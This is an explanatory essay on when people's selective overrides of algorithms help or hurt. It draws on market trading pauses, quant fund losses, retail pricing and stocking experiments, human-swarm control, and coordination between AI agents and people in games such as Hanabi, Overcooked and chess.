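US exchanges responded to the 2010 crash with pauses for individual securities. Under the "limit up–limit down" rule, which took effect in 2013, each security has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If trading can't continue inside the band, the exchange pauses trading in that security for five minutes while the others continue to trade.

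US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015, which severely tested the rule. Of the 1,569 ETFs trading that morning, 302 moved far enough to trigger at least one pause. Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, told investors' representatives that some exchange-traded products had sold at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as reported in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

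Pausing trading in individual securities can interfere with the arbitrage that keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. Suppose a fund holds two shares, each worth $50, in different companies. The market falls by 10%. The first share drops to $45, but the exchange has paused trading in the second, so its last price is still $50. A program that adds up the latest prices values the holdings at $95, although they are probably worth about $90. A trader considering buying the fund at $88 could sell the first share as a hedge but not the second, and may therefore offer much less or nothing at all.

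When the fund itself is paused, its holdings keep trading, but nobody can buy the fund to bring its price back in line with theirs until the pause ends. A firm that has already sold the holdings but not yet bought the fund has to carry the risk of the unfinished trade for five minutes.

Showing that the pauses caused the discounts is much harder. An exchange pauses a security only after its price has moved a long way, so a fund with several pauses and a large discount may have had the discount first. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of firms willing to take the other side. Funds were more likely to be paused if they moved closely with the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and less likely if their shares normally traded often relative to the number in existence.

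A fund's size, usual dollar trading volume and usual order book depth did not appear to predict pauses. An ETF that is easy to trade on an ordinary day may therefore offer no special protection during a crash. Gerig and Murphy also found four factors that perfectly separated the funds that paused from those that didn't in a group of 20 very similar US share funds. With so few funds, some of that separation could be due to chance. The analysis explains why funds paused, but it can't show whether traders feared the pauses or just the market, since one would expect a shortage of buyers in either case.

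Without any pauses, some funds would probably have fallen further in the first minutes, although buyers might have returned sooner. Halting all trading would have kept fund prices from diverging from the prices of their holdings, because neither could trade. US rules suspend all share trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, but the index did not fall that far. Nobody has reliably estimated prices under either alternative, so that morning can't establish that partial pauses were worse than both.

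The pauses also involved no human judgement on the day. People had written the rule years earlier, and machines applied it to each security separately. The case resembles a selective override only in that the rule blocked some trades even when other trades depended on them.

### The funds that cut their positions in August 2007

Many quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to choose hundreds or thousands of positions, lost large sums in the second week of August 2007 while the wider stock market was calm. By the following week, newspapers were reporting losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to these funds' records, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type.

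The strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, expecting both to move back. With N shares, the weight of share i on day t is

−(1/N) × (return of share i on day t − 1 − average return on day t − 1).

If three shares returned 3%, 0% and −3%, their average return is zero, so the fund sells the first short, ignores the second and buys an equal amount of the third. Because the purchases and short sales always balance, a rise or fall in the whole market has little effect on the fund, provided it keeps both.

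Such strategies had become less profitable as more money went into them. The simulated one earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 and 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. Funds borrowed more to make up for this. Khandani and Lo assumed leverage of 8 to 1, which means that each dollar of capital supports four dollars of purchases and four of short sales. At that leverage, the simulated fund lost 4.64% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.33% on Wednesday and 11.43% on Thursday, then gained 23.67% on Friday.

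Anyone who held the same positions all week lost 1.72%, an ordinary result. But many managers had cut their positions by Thursday and missed part of the recovery. The daily returns allow a rough estimate of what this cost, assuming that one fund's sales would not have affected prices and ignoring trading costs.

| What the fund did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept all positions | −1.7% |
| Halved them on Wednesday evening | −7.8% |
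| Closed them all on Wednesday evening | −14.0% |
| Halved them on Thursday evening | −13.6% |
| Closed them all on Thursday evening | −25.4% |

Halving the positions was worse than keeping them but better than closing them. When any single fund reduces all its positions in proportion, its gains and losses shrink by the same share, so by this measure a partial cut can't be worse than both keeping and closing the positions. A manager who closed only the purchases, or only the short sales, could have done worse than both, but Khandani and Lo describe funds that reduced their exposure in general.

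A fund that fully deferred to its model could still have cut its positions. The 1.72% loss is the sum of the daily returns, which assumes that the fund kept its positions the same size in dollars. If the model had instead reset its leverage to 8 to 1 every evening, it would have shrunk the positions after each loss and missed some of Friday's gain. Compounding the same returns gives that fund a loss of about 5.5%, even with no human override.

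The case for harm is stronger when all the funds are considered together. They had built their models from the same historical data and often used the same commercial risk software, so they held many of the same shares without having agreed on a common plan. Their shared conventions had unintentionally coordinated them, so each fund's result depended on what the others did with their positions.

Khandani and Lo suggest that the trouble began when at least one large fund or bank trading desk quickly sold a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had sold short. The similar funds then cut their own positions, a response Khandani and Lo call "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", and the cuts moved the same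 prices further in the same direction.

Price movements that week support this account. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general sell-off can't explain the losses on those days. The losses were most severe among medium-sized companies, where such strategies are profitable and practical. The rapid recovery on Friday also suggests that heavy selling, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices. Khandani and Lo nonetheless describe their conclusions as tentative.

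Khandani and Lo's later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), revises the timing and adds another cause. Records of individual transactions showed signs that funds had been reducing their positions throughout July. The simulations suggest a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday, 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally buy when others want to sell also temporarily withdrew. Some of the losses later that week may therefore have come from these firms' absence rather than from managers losing confidence in their models.

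Prices would probably have recovered with smaller losses if every fund had kept its positions after the first sales, instead of some selling and others holding. Losses would probably have been larger if every fund had sold everything. A suspension of trading was the only full stop that might have led to a better outcome, but it would have frozen a stock market that was working normally for most other investors.

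Many of the cuts weren't voluntary, either. A fund that trades with borrowed money has to stay within its lenders' limits, and a loss of 25% in three days could easily push it past them. It's also unfair to judge the managers of 2007 by Friday's recovery, because they couldn't have known on Thursday evening that prices would rebound. In 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after mounting losses on positions it couldn't sell quickly, and a group of banks had to rescue it.

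### Investors who override a formula

None of these cases measures how well people choose which of a model's trades to reject. The fund manager Joel Greenblatt described a more direct comparison in *Adding Your Two Cents May Cost You a Lot Over the Long Term* (2012). His firm used a formula to pick shares in companies that looked cheap and profitable. Clients could have the firm trade for them on a fixed schedule, or choose shares from the formula's list and decide when to trade.

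Over two years from May 2009, accounts that followed the schedule gained 84.1% after expenses. Accounts whose owners made their own choices from the same list gained 59.4%. The S&P 500 gained 62.7%. Greenblatt found that these owners tended to avoid the shares that later rose most, often because the companies had alarming problems at the time. They also tended to sell after poor results.

This looks like selection loss, since leaving out one share doesn't change what the others earn. Skipping shares at random would have matched the full list on average. The clients did considerably worse, which suggests that their reasons for skipping shares were misleading. Some of the gap may have come from holding cash while the market rose, which is a decision about timing, not about particular shares.

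The comparison covers one firm during a single strong period for stocks. Clients chose their own account type, and those who wanted to make their own decisions may have differed from the others in wealth or tolerance for losses. Greenblatt also had a commercial interest in showing that his formula worked best when clients left it alone. The index is a stand-in for full manual control, because nobody knows what these clients would have earned by picking shares without the formula. If they would have matched the index, their overrides did slightly worse than both leaving the formula alone and full manual control, but many private investors earn less than the index when they pick their own shares.

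## Field records and laboratory experiments with people

Retailers have run cleaner comparisons than Greenblatt's by randomizing where a manager's override takes effect. But most of these business decisions are separate from each other, so researchers studying linked decisions have mostly had to use games and simulated robots.

### Merchants who overrode a stocking tool

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and the merchants in charge of those products could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the other 85%.

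The merchants overrode about 71% of the recommendations, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. That average is somewhat uncertain because it was significant only at the 10% level in several of the study's checks. The differences between types of product were much clearer. Overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones.

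A likely reason is that a new product has a short sales record, so the tool has little data, while a merchant may know why demand is about to rise. An old product's record already contains most of the relevant information. The merchants would have done better than the tool if they had overridden it only on the growing products, so their loss looks like selection loss.

Mismatch loss is a less likely explanation because keeping an oil filter on the shelf usually doesn't change what a store earns from a wiper blade. Some parts, such as brake discs and pads, sell together, but the pattern held when the analysis excluded products that might complement each other.

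The experiment shows that selective override was worse than full deference. It had no group of merchants working without the tool, so it does not show whether selective override was also worse than full manual control.

### Overrides that improved a forecast

A later experiment at a car parts chain, with 24 merchants and 17,476 products, had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used, instead of its final decisions. Profits were 4.92% higher than when the algorithm worked alone.

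The merchants' changes also made the forecasts more accurate for growing products. Kesavan and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and actual demand. The error fell from 5.98 to 2.35 for growing products and hardly changed for established products (2.26 to 2.25).

Their analysis gives a condition for when such a change helps. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the amount by which the merchant changes the forecast. The remaining error is ε + η, and its variance is

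var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The second term is the noise the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant tends to raise forecasts that were too low and lower those that were too high. Leaving aside any constant bias, the change helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). In this experiment, the merchants added 2,361 to the variance through their own noise but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors, a net reduction of about 1,770. A merchant with useful knowledge can still make forecasts worse if the noise they add increases the variance by more than their knowledge reduces it.

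Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model leaves out this benefit. The merchants' overrides were related to the algorithm's errors, and strongly enough to pay.

The merchants were less good at deciding when to intervene. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by gross margin, the top 30% accounted for the entire net gain from the merchants' adjustments. Adjustments lowered profits in three of the four lowest-margin tenths. By these estimates, allowing changes only to the top 30% would have increased the total gain by about 7%. But among established products, merchants changed 79% of the forecasts for low-margin items, almost as many as the 82% they changed for high-margin ones.

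The results of the two experiments may have differed partly because people intervened at different stages. Merchants in the earlier experiment replaced the algorithm's stocking decisions, whereas in the later one the algorithm worked out new decisions from a new forecast. The tools and products also differed, so the comparison can't isolate this effect, and the later experiment had no group working without the algorithm. In both experiments, merchants helped most with growing products.

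### Linked prices at Zara

Pricing decisions at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, depend on each other more than these stocking decisions do. Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country usually sets new prices every week. In 2008 the company tested a tool that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the tool more widely but left the final decision to the managers.

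*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the price recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where franchises ran them. When managers deviated, they mostly set a lower price. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by 19.9%.

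Company rules link these prices over time. A price can't go up again during the sale. Products that had the same price during the season must keep matching prices, and a group that was more expensive can never become cheaper than one that cost less. Two groups can reach the same price, but from then on their prices must stay equal.

Suppose a manager cuts a group of €19.95 tops to €14.95, the price of a second group. A week later, the best plan might have been to sell the first group at €16.95 and the second at €12.95. The override has ruled out that plan and reduced the options in every later week, because the two groups now share a price that can only fall.

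The remaining advice does adjust, however, because the tool recalculates its recommendations each week from current prices and stock, not as if the manager had followed its earlier advice. This should limit mismatch loss, but not the loss from options that are no longer available. The new plan may also wrongly assume that the manager will follow it. In the theoretical example with five states, a similar assumption sent people into a state they handled badly.

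The managers deviated from the tool's recommendations largely because of their old way of working. Before the tool, they cut prices when stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, and merged groups to reduce how many prices they had to set. The tool was designed to increase revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that the probability of an override rose by about one percentage point for each extra week a product was expected to take to sell out.

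For each additional price category within a type of clothing, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. The managers of Zara's own stores therefore overrode it most often when pricing was most complex, which is also when a person would find it hardest to foresee how one price affects the others.

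Zara later changed the tool's display. Showing managers the revenue measure that the tool was maximising had no clear effect. When the display also showed the previous year's figure for comparison, adherence among franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the company made the changes everywhere at once and other conditions may have changed too, so we can't tell from the records how much revenue the overrides had cost.

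The 2008 pilot allows some comparison with manual pricing. Nobody assigned countries to accept every recommendation during the later sales, so the size of any loss compared with accepting them all is unknown.

### Where the average combination falls

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), described earlier, is the best benchmark for separate decisions. In it, the average human-AI combination scored between people alone and AI alone, roughly five-sixths of the way from the worse to the better.

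People can get a result in that position without much skill at choosing when to override. With separate tasks, a person who followed the better source at random five times out of six would get the same result. But it does mean that selection loss isn't typically severe enough to push the outcome below both alternatives. It is therefore possible but unlikely that the car-parts merchants in the first experiment would earn less profit with the tool than without it.

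The experiments with hotel reviews and bird photographs suggest that overriding helps when the person is better at the task than the system. Someone who is worse at the task probably also finds it harder to tell which of the system's answers are wrong. The merchants fit this pattern, since their overrides helped on growing products, where they probably had better information than the system.

Newer experiments have not overturned the benchmark, and the 2026 analysis of generative AI by the same three researchers had results in the same direction. In the recent car-parts case, overriding the forecasts improved both accuracy and profit, but there was no manual condition, so the results can't be compared on the same scale.

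### Two advisers and one pool of aircraft

When decisions are linked, a person has to work out which one caused a bad result before correcting it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, tested this with a naval battle game. Each of the 26 players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. In games of up to seven minutes, players made one decision each minute and had 30 seconds to make it.

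One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send out in defence, and another recommended how many to use for the attack. The researchers had trained the two together, without any human taking part. During training, the component that evaluated each adviser's choices had information about the whole game, but each adviser based its advice only on its own region. In play, the advisers coordinated through habits learned in training, not by exchanging plans.

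The players' decisions were linked because both regions drew on the same five aircraft. An aircraft flew for at most two minutes after launch and could not fly again, so using one early also left one fewer for later.

Defence timing affected the score more than attack timing did. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, while the defence adviser tended to recommend launching them immediately and together. But after a bad game, many players kept their approach to defence and changed the attack. Those who had attacked early often attacked late in the next game. After a good game, they mostly kept the same timing, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

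Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. If so, players were overriding the advice that mattered less and keeping the advice that hurt their results more, which would produce selection loss even when decisions are linked.

Players may instead have delayed the attack to keep more aircraft available for defence, since both drew on the same pool. A player who correctly concluded that the defence had failed might well have done this. Parakh and Feigh themselves suggest that players associated losses with too little defence. They asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser, but they did not analyse those answers and inferred blame only from the moves.

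The sample was also small. Each player contributed several pairs of consecutive games, so there were fewer independent observations than games. Players became more defensive after heavy losses than after large gains (p = 0.043), but the difference was not significant when the researchers included smaller losses and gains (p = 0.135).

Players could do better by overriding the advisers at the right moments than by always following both. The researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easiest games, and even the fully trained ones gave advice that didn't maximise the score. But overriding the advice could lead to situations that had rarely or never come up in the advisers' training, where their next recommendations might be worse. The algorithm's bad advice for State 3 in the five-state example shows the same weakness.

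The experiment compared players' responses to good and bad games. It had no games without advisers, and the paper doesn't report what the advisers would have scored alone. The results therefore can't show whether players who overrode their advisers did better or worse than they would have without advisers, or than the advisers would have done alone.

### One piece of the best plan

A person may also follow one part of a good plan and decide the rest alone. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri studied this in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), using a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns workers to chop, cook and plate four burgers, aiming to finish in as few time steps as possible.

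In the harder version, which 1,011 people played, the chef left after two rounds. The players then had four rounds with only two workers, whose speeds differed.

| Worker | Steps to chop | Steps to cook | Steps to plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The best plan takes 34 steps. It looks odd because the server cooks two of the burgers despite being slow at it. Otherwise, too much of the cooking would have to wait for the sous-chef. Because the server is busy cooking, the sous-chef has to plate two burgers.

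The researchers trained a neural network to play well and used it to produce short tips. Their main method selected the action that would most improve a player's result. A simpler method selected actions that were common in the best plan but that players often failed to take. Earlier players chose a third tip by voting for the advice they thought most useful. The researchers randomly assigned each new player to see one of these tips or none.

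| Tip shown in the last four rounds | Average steps in the final round |
|---|---|
| None | 37.82 |
| "Server should cook twice" (main method) | 37.14 |
| "Server should cook once" (earlier players) | 37.62 |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" (simpler method) | 38.37 |
| Best plan, carried out in full | 34 |

The tip about plating is correct as part of the best plan, but players who saw it took longer than both the full plan and players who saw no tip. The difference from players without a tip was small, at 0.55 steps, or about 1.5% of the time taken. Bastani and colleagues don't report a direct test of this difference. If their other tests used the averages in the table, those tests imply that it is at least 2.4 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

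Mismatch loss is one possible cause, because the tip suits the plan it came from but may not fit the player's own. In the original plan, the sous-chef's two turns at plating make sense because the server is cooking. If a player keeps the server away from the stove, following the tip takes the sous-chef, the faster cook, away from cooking to do a job the server could finish in half the time.

The results over time suggest another explanation. In the first round with two workers, players with the plating tip and players with no tip took almost the same time, 38.74 and 38.73 steps. Players without a tip kept improving, while those with the tip stopped improving after the second of the four rounds, at about 38.4 steps. The tip may have slowed their learning by drawing attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to gain much. Bastani and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind.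 It is hard to separate from a mismatch, because players also followed the tips more often as they gained experience, so the effect of a mismatch would also appear gradually.

The results for the other tips show that following only part of a plan isn't always harmful. The tip "Server should cook once" is a compromise between the best plan and the habit players had learned with three workers, when it was best for the server never to cook. Players who saw this tip did slightly better than those who saw none.

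The tip "Server should cook twice" helped most, although many players distrusted it at first. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. These players also began to adopt parts of the best plan that nobody had shown them. In the final round, 19% of them matched the best possible time, compared with less than 1% in every other group. One correct action can therefore help people discover the actions that go with it, provided they have time to practise. One player reported doing worse with the tip, failing again with it in the next round and then giving it up.

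One difference from selective override is that players in the experiment saw a single instruction from the best plan, rather than a complete plan from which they removed the parts they disliked. In early trials, the researchers offered combinations of tips, but people couldn't put such complicated advice into practice even when it was part of an optimal strategy.

### When to intervene in a robot swarm

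Each robot in a swarm follows simple rules, such as staying near its neighbours and matching their direction. The group's movement results from these rules, so there is no plan that an operator could read and edit. An operator who sends a command while the robots are still settling may reach some of them before they have formed a group, which can split the swarm.

Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases in which a swarm does better if the operator waits before intervening. It contrasts with "neglect tolerance", which describes how quickly a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it. The total time is the operator's delay plus the time the swarm takes to settle after the command. If the swarm takes 60 seconds to settle after an immediate command, but only 25 after a command given 20 seconds later, waiting reduces the total from 60 to 45 seconds. Waiting helps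 as long as each second of delay shortens the settling time by more than one second.

The best moment to intervene is difficult to find in practice. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) explains that finding it exactly requires calculating how long the swarm would take to converge for commands given at many different times. It suggests estimating the moment roughly from the time since the last intervention, how closely the robots stay together and how accurately they keep to their direction.

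The loss here comes from when the operator intervenes, even if the command is right. Intervening may still not be "worse than both" leaving the robots alone and steering each one by hand. If only the operator knows where the swarm should go, the robots won't get there on their own, so an early command that adds 15 seconds is better than none. Steering every robot by hand would also be impractical for a large swarm.

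A more recent paper, *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), tested two ways of controlling a swarm through a helper robot that herds the others like a sheepdog. Participants either steered the helper directly or gave it higher-level commands, such as moving in an arc around the swarm or driving it from behind. The higher-level commands reduced participants' workload and made control more efficient.

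Participants suggested combining the two methods, so that they could take over the steering when the swarm split or scattered unexpectedly. This would be selective override, but the experiment only compared the methods separately. A combination might work because the helper's commands are defined relative to the swarm's outline. After a person had moved the robots, the next command would start from their new positions rather than the positions expected under an earlier plan.

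### Which studies compared all three conditions

Only the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis routinely measured full deference, full manual control and selective override, but most of their decisions were separate judgements. Among the tasks with linked decisions, the kitchen game comes closest to measuring all three.

| Study | Full deference | Full manual control | Selective override | Linked decisions |
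|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha, stocking | Yes | No | Yes | Few |
| Kesavan and colleagues, forecasts | Yes | No | Yes, of the forecast | Few |
| Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, prices | No | In the pilot only | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), 106 experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Parakh and Feigh, aircraft | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues, kitchen | Calculated | Yes | One tip only | Yes |
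| *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* | Partly, through commands | Yes | No | Yes |

No study in the table let people edit a complete, coordinated plan and then compared the result with both alternatives. The evidence for selection loss in people is therefore much stronger than the evidence for mismatch loss. Only the plating tip result was worse than both alternatives in a linked task, and slower learning could explain it.

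Researchers could easily make the missing comparison with the kitchen game. One group would play without help. Another would watch a program assign the workers and could replace any assignment. The third condition, the program's full plan without overrides, needs no players because each task takes a fixed number of steps and the plan always finishes in 34. Having the program assign the workers would also avoid the trouble people had following several tips at once.

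Further dividing the players who could override into two equal groups would help identify the cause of any loss. For the first group, the program would keep its original assignments wherever it still could. For the second, it would recalculate the remaining assignments after every change. Poor choices of what to override would harm both groups, but a mismatch between the player's changes and the rest of the plan would mainly harm the first.

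## Tests of AI agents that coordinate with each other

Researchers can replace one member of a team of AI agents with an unfamiliar partner and replay the same task thousands of times. In the cooperative games they use most, a pair of AI agents corresponds to full deference to the AI, and a pair of people corresponds to full manual control. A mixed pair resembles selective override, because a person chooses one player's actions and an AI agent chooses the other's. The match is imperfect because the person controls one player from the start instead of rejecting particular actions.

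### How agents learn conventions that outsiders don't know

Developers often train cooperating agents by self-play, in which copies of an agent play together and training reinforces whatever raises their joint score. This process doesn't favour choices that an unfamiliar partner would understand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from separate training runs settle on different levers and match about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They could have scored 0.9 by choosing the tenth lever, the only one with a different score.

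Conventions can also give actions a hidden meaning. In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they cooperate to build five coloured stacks in numerical order, for at most 25 points. To give a hint, a player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use the hint "blue" to get a partner to play the leftmost card, whatever its colour.

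Suppose a person overrides one of these agents and gives the hint "blue" because the partner holds a valuable blue card. The hint is true, but the partner responds by playing its leftmost card, which may lose a life. Blocking a "blue" hint can also mislead the partner if it has learned that no "blue" hint means its leftmost card is unsafe. The replacement action here may be harmless in itself, and the loss comes from the other agent's response, whereas in the aircraft example the two manoeuvres conflicted physically.

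### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, varying the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another responded to the same hint by playing its second card.

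Their remedy, called other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each agent during training, so a convention tied to a particular colour stops working. Combined with an extra training task, it raised the average score with unfamiliar agents to 22.07. It didn't remove every private convention, since one agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

The researchers then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good score with other AI agents didn't guarantee a good score with people. Pairs of one person and one agent did worse than pairs of agents, but the experiment had no pairs of people, so it doesn't show whether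 two people would have done better than the mixed pairs.

Another approach, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), trains an agent to interpret its partner's earlier actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent relies on what a hint literally reveals. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 with familiar partners and 20.41 with separately trained ones, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions therefore lowered the score in familiar teams by about 3.5 points but nearly eliminated the loss from unfamiliar partners.

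*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares 425 online games played by pairs of people, 2,040 games from an earlier study that paired people with AI agents, and 4,900 simulated games played by pairs of AI agents. The average score depends on whether a team keeps its points when it loses its third life.

| Pair | Points lost with the third life | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
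| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two AI agents | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| One person and one AI agent | 7.2 | 12.1 |

Mixed pairs did worse than both AI pairs and human pairs under the stricter scoring, but about as well as AI pairs under the other. Their results also varied by AI partner. Under the stricter scoring, they averaged 12.1 with one of the three partners and only 2.9 with another. The comparison is uneven because the AI agents in the simulated games weren't the ones that played with people, and the online players came from a community that publishes its own conventions.

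Plays of cards that no hint had pointed out give more direct evidence about conventions. Fukushima and colleagues used the literal content of the hints and the visible cards to calculate how often these plays should fail. For pairs of people, 68.5% should have failed, but only 22.3% did. For people with AI partners, 72.2% should have failed, and 84.3% did. A plausible explanation is that people looked for meaning in the AI's choices that wasn't there. Fukushima and colleagues caution that these failure rates alone can't prove that anyone misread a signal.

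### Overcooked with people

Overcooked is a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points.

Self-play agents developed habits that got in people's way. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept walking in one direction and colliding with the person until the person gave way.

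Carroll and colleagues compared these agents with one they had trained alongside a model of human play. Sixty people each played five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens it also did better with a person than two people did together, so a team of people and agents doesn't have to do worse than one under full manual control.

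The overall difference between agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games in which people seemed to be testing or obstructing the agent. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over agents trained in a small population remained.

A planning program in the same study shows that recalculating after each deviation may not be enough. The program worked out the best plan for both cooks, took its own first step, observed what the partner did and then planned again. It did very well with a copy of itself but far worse with a simulated person, largely because each new plan relied on the partner moving with perfect efficiency from then on. It did better when it had an exact model of its partner, but when the model was slightly wrong, the pair often got stuck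 in a loop. Zara's pricing tool, which also recalculates after overrides, may have a similar weakness.

Two good plans can also produce nothing when a person follows one and an agent follows the other. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and the agent adds onions, as it learned in training. The mixed soup is worthless. This is a mismatch loss, because either soup would have scored if both cooks had used the same ingredient.

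### Chess engines that share moves with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies chess teams in which a strong engine and a weak one control the same pieces, whereas in Hanabi and Overcooked each player controls their own actions. A coin toss before each move decides which engine makes it, and the engines can't consult each other. The weak engine, Maia, imitates human players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

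The strong engine's best move may lead to a position where only another very precise move works. If the weak engine moves next, it will probably miss that move. The loss resembles the one in the five-state example, where good advice took people to a state they then handled badly.

Hamade and colleagues built three engines that allow for the weak partner. The "tree" engine searches ahead using Maia's predictions of likely moves. The "expector" engine considers the four possible results of the next two coin tosses and chooses the move with the highest average chance of winning. The "attuned" engine is a version of the superhuman engine Leela that they retrained on games between mixed teams. They tested each engine alone against Leela, then teamed with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. A score of 50% means the sides are equal.

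| Strong engine | Alone against Leela | With Maia, against Leela and Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% |
| Attuned | 12.5% | 55.0% |

All three new engines lose badly to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when both sides have a weak partner. In a second format, where the strong engine chooses the type of piece and Maia chooses the move, the new engines scored between 55% and 60%. The engine that plays best when it chooses every move is therefore not the best when someone else chooses some of them, which agrees with Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result about advice that people only partly follow.

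Some of the advantage came from exploiting the opposing team's weak player. A version of the expector that tried only to help its own partner scored 57.0%, and one that tried only to set traps for the weak opponent scored 62.5%. The gains also depended on knowing which weak engine would take over. With a different one of about the same strength but an unfamiliar style, the expector's score fell to 44%.

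One result comes close to the three-way comparison. Two copies of Maia shared each move, one choosing the type of piece and the other the move, and scored 27.5% against a team of Leela and Maia. A single copy of Maia scored 40% against the same kind of team. Deferring entirely to either copy would give 40%, so the mixture appears worse than both. But the copy choosing the move drew it at random from Maia's probabilities. If the single copy always played its most probable move, that randomness could explain the gap. Two copies that both drew at random from the same probabilities would together produce exactly the same mix of moves as one copy drawing at random alone.

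### Where this research stands in 2026

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are more than 700 papers on Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. In almost all of them, researchers train and test an agent in the same kitchen. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training across many kitchens might force self-play agents to learn more general habits, like those people use.

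Agents trained across many kitchens cope better with new kitchens and new people, but they still form conventions. Zhang and colleagues found that when a cook held an onion near a pot in one kitchen, some separately trained agents tended to use the pot and others tended to walk away to the left. In a simpler game, two agents had to meet at one of two places. With a new partner in a new setting, agents trained by self-play in varied surroundings scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners.

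The new method combines both kinds of variety and trains the agent to predict what will happen next, including its partner's move. In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored higher than five earlier methods, and people rated it as less frustrating and better at adapting to them. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people scored higher with one of those earlier methods in the ring-shaped kitchen than with an expert human partner.

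Human-AI pairs still usually score below AI pairs. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports this gap from a test with 40 people and attributes it to differences in how much Overcooked they had played. The gap may therefore reflect limited skill as well as unfamiliar conventions.

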